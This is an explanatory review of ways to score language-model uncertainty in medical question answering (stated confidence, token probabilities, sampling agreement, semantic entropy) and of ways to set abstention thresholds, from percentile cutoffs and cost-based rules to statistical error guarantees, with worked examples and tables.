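Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was right, so that they only had to compare two numbers, but they still hardly responded to the threshold. Larger models may do better. Moon notes that four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study abstained more as $t$ rose, though at $t = 0.75$ and $t = 0.9$ each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

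*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that a model's confidence does affect whether it abstains. The paper uses a statistical model to predict abstention from confidence, adjusting for the difficulty of each question, and to estimate the confidence at which a language model is equally likely to answer or abstain. This is compatible with Moon's result, because a model can decline the questions it is least sure of and still use a cutoff that the prompt barely changes. A developer who wants to control the cutoff therefore needs to obtain the confidence as a number and apply the threshold outside the model.

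### Asking for a number

The obvious way to score a model's uncertainty is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) asked nine models 2,522 MedQA questions, requesting an answer letter and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each. Asking for confidence adds a few words to the reply and works with any chatbot.

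The confidence scores were nearly useless for most of the models. Typical scores ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1 70B to 100 for GPT-3.5, and nearly all scores were multiples of five. AUROC ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to 0.70 for GPT-4o. At the best cutoff for GPT-3.5, 95% of its right answers passed, but so did 91% of its wrong ones.

Round confidence scores also make it hard to withhold a chosen share of answers. Suppose a developer wants to withhold the least confident 10%, but the model has given half of all its answers a score of 90 and the other half 95. No cutoff selects 10%, so the system must withhold half of the answers, withhold none, or choose at random among those scored 90.

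Models were also overconfident in other medical tests. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of 150 radiology questions, in which GPT-3.5 rated its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher for all of its wrong answers and GPT-4 did so for 77% of its own. Maximin Lange, who tests models on medical cases with colleagues at King's College London and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that recommendations for patients whose context was new to the model carried the same numeric confidence as those for textbook cases. This evidence is anecdotal, but these are the cases in which a doctor would most want the stated confidence to drop.

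One explanation is that models imitate how people write about confidence, and people use figures like "100% sure" loosely. Asking in two steps may help. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) had the model answer a question, then reread both and rate its certainty. Larger models tended to give more reliable ratings. Bentegeac and colleagues likewise found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in more accurate models. All nine of their models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may give more useful numbers.

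### Reading the probability of the answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the answer is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as a confidence score. This score requires no extra text and only one call to the model, but the provider has to make the probabilities available.

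Bentegeac and colleagues recorded these probabilities for the same replies. The probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did in all nine models, with AUROCs from 0.70 for GPT-3.5 to 0.87 for GPT-4o. When a model was wrong, it had often spread its probability over several letters. The table shows GPT-4o's results at the best cutoff for each signal.

| GPT-4o on MedQA | Stated confidence | Token probability |
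|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Right answers above the cutoff | 66% | 79% |
| Wrong answers above the cutoff | 26% | 13% |
| Accuracy above the cutoff | 95% | 98% |
| Accuracy below the cutoff | 79% | 66% |

GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right. A system that released only the answers above the token-probability cutoff would cover about 72% of the questions, with a selective accuracy of 98%. But about two thirds of the answers it withheld would have been right, and its effective reliability would fall from 78% to about 69%. Using the cutoff is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does roughly twice as much harm as a right answer does good. These figures also slightly overstate the cutoff's performance, because Bentegeac and colleagues chose it on the same questions they used to test it.

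The best cutoff for GPT-4o rounds to 100%, so even an answer with a probability of 99% would have fallen below it. The probabilities are too high, but they are still useful for ranking answers. A developer who picked a sensible-sounding cutoff such as 80% would let most of the errors through.

Two related measures use more than the probability of the chosen letter. The entropy of the letters, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the options, did about as well. Perplexity, which combines the probabilities of every token in the reply, did worse. For Llama 3.1 70B, its AUROC was 0.77, against 0.84. This makes sense because most of the reply was a fixed template ("The correct answer is...") that has nothing to do with medicine.

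Language matters for small models. On exam questions from mainland China, the AUROC of the answer letter's probability fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B, not much better than guessing. In English, the signal worked about equally well on questions about basic science and clinical knowledge.

Lack of access to token probabilities is a bigger obstacle. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because neither gave users these probabilities at the time, and Machcha and colleagues left out OpenAI's reasoning models for the same reason. The method also makes less sense when a model reasons before answering. If it has just written three paragraphs arguing for option C, the letter C is almost certain to come next, whether or not the argument is sound and even if there was doubt earlier in the text.

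Written answers need a different calculation. One option is to add up the surprise of every token, a score that Testoni and Calixto call G-NLL:

$$\text{G-NLL}=-\sum_{i}\ln p(y_i\mid x,y_1,\ldots,y_{i-1}).$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer, which the model generates by choosing the most likely token at each step. A higher score means more uncertainty. Longer answers tend to score higher because they have more terms. Averaging over the tokens removes that effect, but both versions still mix uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about wording. For example, a model may put nearly all its probability on answers that say the patient's kidneys are failing, but split that probability between "renal failure" and "kidney failure".

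### Asking the same question again

Asking the model the same question several times avoids both problems. The developer turns on some randomness in the model's choice of tokens, collects the answers, and uses the share that match the most common answer as a confidence score. This requires no access to probabilities. Researchers first used the method, called self-consistency, to raise accuracy by taking the most common answer as final.

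Karan Singhal and colleagues at Google tried this in their 2023 work on Med-PaLM, an early medical language model. They sampled 41 answers to each MedQA question from Flan-PaLM, the model on which they built Med-PaLM, and deferred the questions on which those answers agreed least. With 45% of the questions deferred, accuracy on the rest was 82.5%, up from 67.6% when the model answered everything.

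The system achieved that 15-point gain by answering only 55 questions in every 100, of which it got about 45 right. Without deferral it would have got about 68 right, so it could have correctly answered roughly half of the questions it deferred. Effective reliability hardly changed, rising from about 35% to 36%. Deferral may still be worthwhile if the system passes the deferred questions to a doctor, who then sees 45 questions instead of 100. The experiment is mostly of historical interest now that models get far more of MedQA right.

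Generating 41 answers takes about 41 times as much computation as generating one. Later researchers used fewer. Testoni and Calixto drew ten for each question and shuffled the answer options each time, so that a preference for the first option, for example, would show up as disagreement. The amount of randomness, called the temperature, seems to matter less than one might expect. Raising it from 0.6 to 1.0 hardly changed their ranking of the models, although the accuracy and calibration of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-70B, got worse.

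### Semantic entropy

Counting agreement is easy when the answers are letters, but with written answers the system must first decide which ones mean the same thing. The share of answers in the largest group also doesn't reflect how the remaining answers are spread. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar addressed both problems in 2023 with semantic entropy.

The model answers the question several times, and a second procedure sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. In the original method, two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model can judge. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" then fall into one group. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

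$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c.$$

(Some versions weight each answer by its probability instead of counting them equally.) Suppose a model answers the question about the tired 71-year-old ten times, choosing calcitriol seven times, ferritin twice and gamma-glutamyl transpeptidase once. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

$$H=-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.25+0.32+0.23=0.80.$$

The entropy is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. If all ten answers agreed, there would be one group with a share of 1, and the entropy would be 0. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, $\ln 10$, or about 2.30.

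| Groups among ten answers | Share of the largest group | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 7, 3 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 5, 5 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 70% | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 0.94 |

Simple agreement, the share of answers in the largest group, is the same for the three 70% rows, while semantic entropy is higher when the remaining answers are more scattered. The two measures can also rank cases in opposite order. An even split between two answers has lower entropy than a 7, 2, 1 split, even though the system has to pick one of two equally popular answers. In that case the largest group's share seems the better guide, because a trigger has to predict whether the released answer is right. With only a few options, the two measures will usually give similar rankings.

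Ten samples can also produce only a limited number of scores. A strong model will answer most questions the same way all ten times, and those answers all get an uncertainty score of zero. A threshold can't separate the wrong ones from the right ones.

Sorting answers by meaning can introduce errors. "Start a beta blocker" and "start metoprolol" are compatible, since metoprolol is a beta blocker. But only the second implies the first, so a strict test that requires each answer to imply the other puts them in different groups and raises the entropy. A looser test might group two different doses of the same drug together and hide a disagreement that is important to the patient. Longer answers are harder to sort because two replies can agree on the diagnosis but differ on the treatment.

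### Which signal works best, and where

Testoni and Calixto made the broadest medical comparison of these signals. They used 1,810 multiple-choice questions, 870 from six common specialties such as cardiology and paediatrics and 940 from five less studied fields such as occupational therapy. Ten open models wrote out answers that included the letter of the option they chose. Testoni and Calixto computed semantic entropy by grouping the answers by letter, so they did not have to compare meanings. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how well semantic entropy works on questions without answer options.

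Semantic entropy was the best signal overall and worked well for nearly all the models, including the smallest. The scores based on token probabilities were generally poor. For two reasoning models, Testoni and Calixto also tried a method that takes less computation. It counts the tokens, self-directed questions and occurrences of "Wait" in the model's reasoning. They fitted a simple regression on 40% of the questions to turn these counts into a confidence score. The table gives the AUROCs on the other 60%.

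| Signal | Answers needed | DeepSeek-R1-70B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 1 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| G-NLL | 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Features of the reasoning | 1 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The reasoning features clearly beat the token scores for DeepSeek-R1-70B but not for s1.1-32B. In both models, longer reasoning went with more errors. The word "wait" predicted errors in DeepSeek-R1-70B but right answers in s1.1-32B, so a developer would have to fit the regression separately for each model. The method also needs marked answers to learn from and a model whose reasoning the developer can read. Where those are available, the method is attractive because it avoids generating ten long chains of reasoning, which is slow and expensive.

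The weak results for token probabilities differ from those of Bentegeac and colleagues, probably because the two groups measured different things. Bentegeac and colleagues took the probability of a single letter that the model gave straight away, while Testoni and Calixto combined the probabilities of all the words in a written answer. On this evidence, repeated sampling is the better choice for written answers, though the probability from a single call may be enough when the answer is just a letter. Neither group compared the letter's probability with semantic entropy on the same replies, so it is unclear how much the nine extra answers needed for semantic entropy would add on a multiple-choice exam.

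Accuracy is a poor guide to how well semantic entropy will work for a given model. Llama-3.2-3B had the highest overall AUROC of the models compared in detail, although it was among the least accurate. GPT-4.1 answered about 90% of the questions in the common specialties correctly, but its AUROC was only about 0.75 in four of those six specialties. One plausible reason is that a weak model makes many errors on questions where it is plainly guessing, which are easy to detect, and a strong model makes fewer errors of this kind. Llama's higher AUROC doesn't make it safer, since it would have to decline far more questions to reach the same selective accuracy.

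Results also varied by specialty. GPT-4.1's AUROC was 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology, but with 145 questions and about 15 errors in each, that gap could be due to chance. Semantic entropy failed more clearly in speech-language pathology, where GPT-4.1 got 31% of questions right and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. But every model scored between 27% and 35% in that specialty, including one with only 3 billion parameters. Faulty answer keys may explain these similar scores, and no uncertainty score could predict which answers a faulty key would mark wrong.

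Differences between question types are more worrying, because the signal was weaker where the models made more mistakes. Questions about procedures and operations were among the hardest, and only one of the ten open models, Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, got more than 70% of them right. But this model, which its developers had trained further on biomedical text, had the worst discrimination and calibration on those questions. A hospital that tested its trigger mainly on diagnosis questions could easily overestimate how many errors the trigger would catch in surgical advice.

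## Setting the threshold by percentile and what it costs in coverage

A percentile threshold uses only the order of the scores, so it works for FAITH scores and semantic entropy, neither of which has a natural pass mark. The developer collects the model's answers to a batch of questions, scores each one, ranks them from worst (lowest factuality or highest uncertainty) to best, and withholds the worst q percent. In a live system, where questions arrive one at a time, the developer uses the score at that cutoff as a fixed threshold for new answers.

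The procedure needs no answer key, so a hospital could run it on last month's questions without further marking. It also allows a fair comparison between scores with different units, such as FAITH, semantic entropy and stated confidence. If each trigger withholds 10% of the same set of answers, coverage is 90% for all of them, and any difference in selective accuracy comes from how well they rank the answers. Zhou and colleagues compared their triggers this way, withholding between 5% and 50% of answers.

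### The error rate after rejection

Suppose a model answers $N$ questions with an overall error rate of $e$. The system withholds a share $q$ of the answers, and the error rate among those is $e_q$. The model made $eN$ errors and the system withholds $q\,e_q N$ of them, so the remaining $(1-q)N$ answers have an error rate of

$$e_{\text{after}}=\frac{e-q\,e_q}{1-q}.$$

Subtracting this from $e$ gives the improvement:

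$$e-e_{\text{after}}=\frac{q}{1-q}\,(e_q-e).$$

Withholding 10% of answers raises accuracy on the rest by one ninth of the difference between the error rate among the withheld answers and the overall error rate. Even if that difference is 45 points, accuracy rises by only five points.

The table compares three ways of choosing which 100 answers to withhold, a cut of 10%, from a hypothetical set of 1,000 that includes 150 errors. Effective reliability is again the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones.

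| Answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Selective accuracy | Effective reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 85.0% | 70% |
| 100 at random | 15 | 85 | 85.0% | 63% |
| 100 by a score whose rejects are 40% wrong | 40 | 60 | 87.8% | 68% |
| 100 by a perfect ranking | 100 | 0 | 94.4% | 80% |

The score in the third row is useful because the answers it rejects are wrong more than twice as often as the average answer. But it rejects only 40 of the 150 wrong answers, and it rejects three right answers for every two wrong ones. Using it makes sense only if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

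When the model is strong, losing some right answers is unavoidable. If only 5% of answers are wrong, withholding 10% removes at least 50 right answers per 1,000, even with a perfect ranking. The best models now get about 5% of MedQA questions wrong, so a percentile that suited an older model can withhold too many right answers from a newer one.

If a paper gives accuracy before and after a cut, a reader can rearrange the formula to calculate the error rate among the rejects, $e_q=(e-(1-q)\,e_{\text{after}})/q$. At a 10% cut, this multiplies any inaccuracy in $e_{\text{after}}$ by nine, so misreading a graph by one percentage point puts $e_q$ off by nine points.

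The error rate among rejected answers is more informative than how often a system declines. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), which covers models that grade clinical answers and may abstain from grading, lists the enrichment of errors among abstained cases as one of the measurements that would establish whether abstention is an effective safety mechanism. In the third row above, the enrichment is 40% divided by 15%, or about 2.7. *I-CALM* (2026), which studies prompts that encourage models to abstain, likewise warns against indiscriminate abstention that also withholds correct answers. Random rejection is the extreme case, with an enrichment of 1.

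### Risk-coverage curves

Each threshold gives a coverage and a selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives a risk-coverage curve. At full coverage, selective risk equals the model's overall error rate. It falls as coverage shrinks if the score is useful, and stays flat if the score is random.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises it in one number, and lower is better. For a random score the area is about $e$. With a perfect ranking the risk is zero until coverage exceeds $1-e$, and at any higher coverage $c$ it is $1-(1-e)/c$. The area is then

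$$\int_{1-e}^{1}\left(1-\frac{1-e}{c}\right)dc=e+(1-e)\ln(1-e),$$

which is about 0.012 for the model with 15% errors. Since both limits depend on $e$, a lower area can mean a better score or simply a more accurate model. The area also gives as much weight to a coverage of 10%, which few developers would accept, as to a coverage of 90%.

The PubMedQA results in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) show why the curve itself is worth examining. PubMedQA is a set of yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical abstracts. A language model split each question into conditions, and a separate, smaller model checked each condition against the sentences of the abstract. Fixed rules turned these checks into an answer, and the confidence score was the gap between supporting and contradicting evidence. Abdaljalil and colleagues repeated this with six language models.

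| Language model | Error rate, full coverage | Error rate, 90% coverage | Error rate, 80% coverage | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% | 0.389 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 0.411 |
| DeepSeek | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.0% | 0.444 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 63.3% | 61.9% | 0.429 |
| Mistral Large | 62.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% | 0.443 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 0.464 |

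On PubMedQA, withholding the least confident 10% or 20% of answers raised the error rate among the remaining answers for all six models. GPT-4o-mini's error rate rose from 51.5% to 56.0% at 80% coverage, so the withheld answers had an error rate of (0.515 − 0.8 × 0.560)/0.2, or about 34%, which is better than its average. At these levels of coverage, Abdaljalil and colleagues' own PubMedQA figures contradict their statement that abstaining substantially reduced error on both of their question sets, often by half.

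Each AURC in the table is still well below the overall error rate, which on its own would suggest a useful score. This may be because the curve falls at much lower coverage, or because many answers share the top confidence score. In the second case, the curve starts well above zero coverage and the area leaves out everything before that point. Chance may also explain some of the smaller differences. All the accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, so each set probably had about 200 questions. The six models answered the same questions and had the same checker.

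On SciFact, a set of scientific claims to verify, the same confidence score worked well. GPT-4o-mini's error rate fell from 60.5% to 50.6% at 80% coverage, which means nearly every withheld answer was wrong. So a score that ranks answers well on one set of questions may not do so on another, even with the same model and checker.

### What a percentile leaves open

A percentile threshold fixes coverage but not risk. In the example above, rejecting 10% of answers leaves an error rate of 12.2% among the rest. If the model had been wrong on 40% of the questions and 60% of the rejected answers had been wrong, the same cut would have left an error rate of 37.8%. Choosing a percentile on one set of questions to reach a target error rate on another is also unreliable. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) set a plain quantile cutoff on MedQA with a target error rate of 10% in *Unanimously Wrong*, but the error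 rate on the test questions was 15.7%.

The share of answers that a fixed threshold withholds also changes with the mix of questions. Suppose the threshold withholds 5% of answers about common conditions and 30% of answers about rare ones. If a fifth of the questions concern rare conditions, the system withholds 10% overall. If half do, it withholds 17.5%. The developer can accept the lower coverage or reset the threshold to withhold 10% again, but resetting it releases answers that the system would have withheld before, even though the questions have become harder. If the developer instead recomputes the percentile for every batch, whether a patient gets an answer depends on what other patients in the batch asked.

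Tied scores make some percentile cutoffs impossible, as happens when a model states its confidence in round numbers. Wang, Wang and Yang had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer each MedQA question eight times, and all eight answers agreed on 59% of the questions. If the trigger is the share of agreeing answers, the system must answer all of those questions or none. Because 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong, no cutoff can bring the selective risk below 13.4%. FAITH is a continuous score, so it produces few ties, but it can't score an answer when none of the answer's claims match the knowledge graph. Such answers can't be ranked, so the developer has to decide separately whether to release them.

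An overall percentile can hide large differences between specialties or groups of patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) calls this an insidious failure mode, because average accuracy usually improves and the system appears to work. The invented numbers below show two groups within the earlier example, in which 40 of the 100 withheld answers were wrong.

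| Group | Questions | Accuracy before | Answers withheld | Coverage | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 86.7% | 80 (38 wrong) | 91% | 90.0% |
| B | 100 | 70.0% | 20 (2 wrong) | 80% | 65.0% |
| Both | 1,000 | 85.0% | 100 (40 wrong) | 90% | 87.8% |

Group B gets fewer answers than before, and a larger share of them are wrong. This can happen if the trigger ranks answers badly for the smaller group, as semantic entropy did in some of the specialties that Testoni and Calixto tested. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* found that selective classification can still work well when the model is equally accurate for every group at full coverage. A separate threshold for each group would equalise coverage but not fix a bad ranking within group B.

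### Setting the threshold by the cost of a mistake

Instead of deciding how many answers to withhold, a developer can start from how bad a mistake would be, as Chow's rule does. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) express the same idea as a scoring rule with a single parameter, $\tau$. A right answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong answer loses $\tau$ and an abstention earns nothing. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, releasing it earns on average

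$$p(1-\tau)-(1-p)\tau=p-\tau,$$

so the system should answer only if $p$ exceeds $\tau$. At $\tau=0.85$, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

If a wrong answer does $h$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is $\tau=h/(1+h)$. *Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an exam that gives one point for a right answer and takes one away for a wrong answer. Here $h=1$, so the threshold is 50%. With $h=3$ it is 75%, and with $h=10$ it is about 91%. A hospital could set a higher $\tau$ for questions about drug doses than for questions about opening hours.

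Under this rule, coverage depends on the questions. If one day's questions are easy, the system might answer nearly all of them, whereas a 10% cut recomputed each day would still withhold a tenth. The rule also applies to each answer separately. Similarly, a developer choosing a percentile should look at the next few answers that would be withheld, rather than the average of all withheld answers. In the example, widening the cut from 10% to 11% withholds ten more answers. If three of them are wrong and seven are right, the wider cut is worthwhile only when $h$ is above 7/3.

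A developer can convert a trigger's score into the probability that the rule needs with logistic regression, but this requires a set of marked answers. Terven and colleagues did it with 500 trivia questions. They asked Qwen3-14B whether each of its own answers was true, took the difference between the model's raw scores for "True" and "False" as $z$, and fitted

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}.$$

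They compared this calibrated filter with a version of the model that they had trained to recognise right answers. On new questions from TriviaQA, the source of the 500, the trained model raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

The result did not carry over to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. Terven and colleagues reused the TriviaQA calibration without refitting it, and the selector scored below zero, which is the score of a system that always abstains. A negative score at a given threshold means that the share of released answers that were correct was below $\tau$, so the estimated probabilities were too high for the new questions. TriviaQA and NQ-Open both consist of short general-knowledge questions, and licensing exams probably differ more from patients' own questions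 than these two sets differ from each other.

### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

Marked answers can also support a statistical guarantee about the error rate. The developer picks a target, say 10% errors among the released answers, and uses a calibration set to find the highest coverage that meets it. An observed error rate below 10% on that set is not enough for a guarantee, because the observed rate differs from the true one by chance, and a search over many cutoffs tends to find one where the observed rate is lower than the true rate.

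Learn-then-Test, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2021, allows for this. The developer chooses a target risk $\alpha$ and an acceptable probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails, and fixes a list of $K$ coverage levels in advance. At each level $c$, the calibration set contains $n_c$ released answers, of which $E_c$ are wrong. Wang, Wang and Yang, who apply the method to medical questions, use the exact binomial test:

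$$p_c=\Pr\left[\text{Bin}(n_c,\alpha)\le E_c\right].$$

Here $p_c$ is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly $\alpha$. A cutoff passes if $p_c$ is at most $\delta/K$, and the system uses the passing cutoff with the highest coverage. Each test has some chance of passing a cutoff whose true error rate exceeds $\alpha$, so dividing $\delta$ by the number of tests, $K$, keeps the total chance of this error at most $\delta$.

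Suppose the calibration set has 500 answers, 75 of them wrong. With a target of $\alpha=10\%$, $\delta=10\%$ and five coverage levels, each test must give a p-value of at most $0.10/5=0.02$.

| Coverage | Answers released | Errors | Observed error rate | $p_c$ | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 450 | 55 | 12.2% | 0.95 | No |
| 80% | 400 | 38 | 9.5% | 0.41 | No |
| 70% | 350 | 22 | 6.3% | 0.010 | Yes |
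| 60% | 300 | 15 | 5.0% | 0.001 | Yes |
| 50% | 250 | 9 | 3.6% | 0.0001 | Yes |

With the obvious method, the developer would choose 80% coverage because the observed error rate of 9.5% is below the 10% target. But if the true error rate were 10%, a sample of 400 answers would still contain 38 or fewer errors about 41% of the time, so the observed rate is weak evidence that the true rate meets the target. With Learn-then-Test, the developer would choose 70% coverage, ten points lower, and could state with 90% confidence that the true error rate of the released answers is at most 10%.

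The cost-based rule happens to give the same 70% cut here if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, which makes an error rate of up to 25% tolerable. The 50 answers between 70% and 80% coverage contain 16 errors, or 32%, which is above that limit. The 50 answers just inside the 70% cut contain 7 errors, or 14%, so they are worth releasing.

Small calibration sets make the test very strict. With 100 marked answers, a cutoff with 70% coverage passes only if at most one of the 70 released answers is wrong. The guarantee holds whatever score the developer uses, but if the score ranks answers badly, few or no cutoffs pass. When Wang, Wang and Yang ran the test on all MedQA questions together, no cutoff passed at any target from 5% to 20%, so they calibrated unanimous and contested questions separately.

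### FactTest and the methods of 2026

*FACTTEST* (Nie, Hou and colleagues, 2024) instead limits the Type I error, the share of all wrong answers that the system releases. In the example with 150 errors in 1,000 answers, the 10% cut released 110 of the errors, a Type I error of 73%. A 5% target would allow only seven.

The threshold comes from the wrong answers in the calibration set alone. The developer sorts their $n_0$ certainty scores from lowest to highest and finds the smallest position $k$ for which

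$$\sum_{j=k}^{n_0}\binom{n_0}{j}(1-\alpha)^j\alpha^{\,n_0-j}\le\delta.$$

The $k$-th score is the threshold, and the system releases only answers that score above it. If no position satisfies the condition, the system declines every question. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, this happens whenever the calibration set has fewer than 59 wrong answers. The best models make about 67 errors on the whole MedQA test set, which is just enough to set a threshold and leaves hardly any errors to check it with.

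A low Type I error doesn't ensure that the released answers are mostly right. A system that releases 7 wrong answers is wrong 3% of the time if it also releases 200 right ones, but 26% of the time if it releases only 20. With a 5% target for Type I error, Nie and colleagues report that accuracy on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, rose from 42% to as much as 84% for the largest model. But on WiCE, where models judge whether evidence supports a claim, the accuracy of OpenLLaMA-7B fell from 73% to 47% with one of the uncertainty scores. For a doctor reading a released answer, selective risk, the share of released answers that are wrong, is more relevant than Type I error.

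Several methods from 2026 therefore return to the error rate among released answers, also called the false discovery rate. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues) calculates an upper limit for this rate, the Clopper-Pearson bound. This is the error rate at which the observed number of errors or fewer would have a probability of only $\delta$. The bound is below the target exactly when the binomial test passes, so this is the Learn-then-Test calculation in another form. COIN differs in its search, which moves from strict cutoffs to looser ones and stops at the first failure, so it doesn't need to divide $\delta$ by the number of cutoffs. In practice the search has to begin at a cutoff that releases enough answers to make passing possible.

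Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, keep the fixed list of cutoffs and the division by $K$. If no cutoff passes, their method reports that the target is unattainable. A developer should follow their theorem rather than their printed algorithm, because the algorithm tests every observed score without the correction that the proof requires. They also offer a simpler but much more cautious limit based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds $\sqrt{\ln(K/\delta)/2n}$ to the observed error rate. In the example, this limit is 13.8% at 70% coverage, and none of the five levels would pass.

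A less demanding aim is to keep the error rate below the target on average over many possible calibration sets, without a confidence level for any single set. An earlier rule, Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC), keeps a running total as more answers are released, subtracting $\alpha$ for each right answer and adding $1-\alpha$ for each wrong one. It picks the highest coverage at which the total is −1 or lower. In the example, the total at 80% coverage is 38 − 0.1 × 400 = −2, so LEC would accept that coverage, while Learn-then-Test rejects it.

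In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which LEC exceeds its target even on average. The total rises and falls as answers are added, so the last point where it is low enough can be low only by chance. Their replacement method starts from a cutoff with a known safety margin and allows only a limited number of further answers. If the true error rate at 60% coverage were known to be 5%, the rate observed in the example, the less strict of their two formulas would allow about 15 more answers out of 500. That would raise coverage to 63%, still below the 70% from Learn-then-Test. Wang, Ye and colleagues describe the method as conservative when the margin is small.

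Lin and Dong's *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) compares such rules on MedMCQA, but the comparison is hard to trust. For Llama 3.1 8B, it reports an error rate of 19.1% when the system releases 50% of its answers and 14.6% when it releases 58.7%. Those rates imply 9.6 errors per 100 questions in the smaller set and 8.6 in the larger one, but the larger set should contain all the answers in the smaller and so have at least as many errors. The paper's own rule, as printed, would also release nothing at its 15% target unless several answers tied for the best score. The rule requires the running total to be about −0.85 or lower at every cutoff, and a single right answer brings it only to −0.15.

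### The assumption behind the guarantees

These methods, and related ones that remove single claims from an answer, all assume that the calibration questions resemble the questions the system will face. Usually, both must be independent draws from the same population. Some proofs need only exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration and future questions together would make no statistical difference. Calibrating on MedQA questions and then answering patients' messages meets neither condition.

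Nie and colleagues relax the assumption for covariate shift, in which the mix of questions and answers changes but the chance that a given answer to a given question is right stays the same. Suppose rare diseases account for 10% of the wrong answers in the calibration set but 30% of those in practice. The developer can keep all the wrong answers about rare diseases and a random 26% of the others, so that rare diseases make up 30% of the wrong answers kept, and then set the threshold as before. This discards two thirds of the wrong answers, and the method needs at least 59 to set a threshold. The developer must also know how the mix has changed, and the correction doesn't help if the model has become less accurate on the same questions, for instance because treatment guidelines have changed.

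The guarantees also cover only the average over all released answers. A system that met a 13% error target overall could still be wrong on 35% of its answers to group B in the earlier table. Calibrating each group separately would reveal this, but each group would then need its own marked answers, and someone with medical knowledge has to mark the answers to free-text questions.

Wang, Wang and Yang conclude that a hospital must calibrate on its own cases and recalibrate when the case mix drifts. The hospital can detect some drift without marking any answers. If a threshold that used to withhold 10% of answers begins to withhold 17%, the questions or the model's behaviour must have changed. A steady 10% is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the model can become less accurate without any change in its scores.

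## The direct comparison of the two triggers on MedQA

The Reject-to-Answer experiment by Zhou and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on whether a factuality score or an uncertainty score is the better trigger in medicine. GPT-4o answered MedQA questions and justified each choice. They gave every answer a FAITH score and an uncertainty score, then withheld the worst-scoring answers under each, from 5% up to 50%. At each cutoff, they measured the accuracy of the remaining answers and the mean FAITH score of their justifications. They also used both triggers to decide when to give GPT-4o retrieved facts.

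Both triggers improved the results, and FAITH improved them more. Zhou and colleagues call the improvement significant, but the main text reports no significance test for this experiment. It shows the results only as curves, without numerical values or confidence intervals, and the definition of the uncertainty score is in an appendix. Zhou and colleagues add that "this advantage" persisted with other language models, but that sentence follows a remark about using FAITH to reduce retrieval, so it may refer to that reduction and not to FAITH's lead over uncertainty.

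### Why only the accuracy curve counts

The rise in the mean FAITH score is not evidence that FAITH is a good trigger, because withholding the answers with the lowest scores raises the mean of the rest whatever the score measures. No other trigger that withholds the same number of answers can produce a higher mean, even one that withholds only wrong answers.

The uncertainty trigger's effect on the mean FAITH score is more informative, because this trigger won't necessarily raise the mean. If the mean rose, GPT-4o's uncertain answers tended to have low FAITH scores, and the two triggers selected some of the same answers.

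The accuracy curve is a fair test, since the answer key doesn't depend on either score and the percentile cutoffs favour neither trigger.

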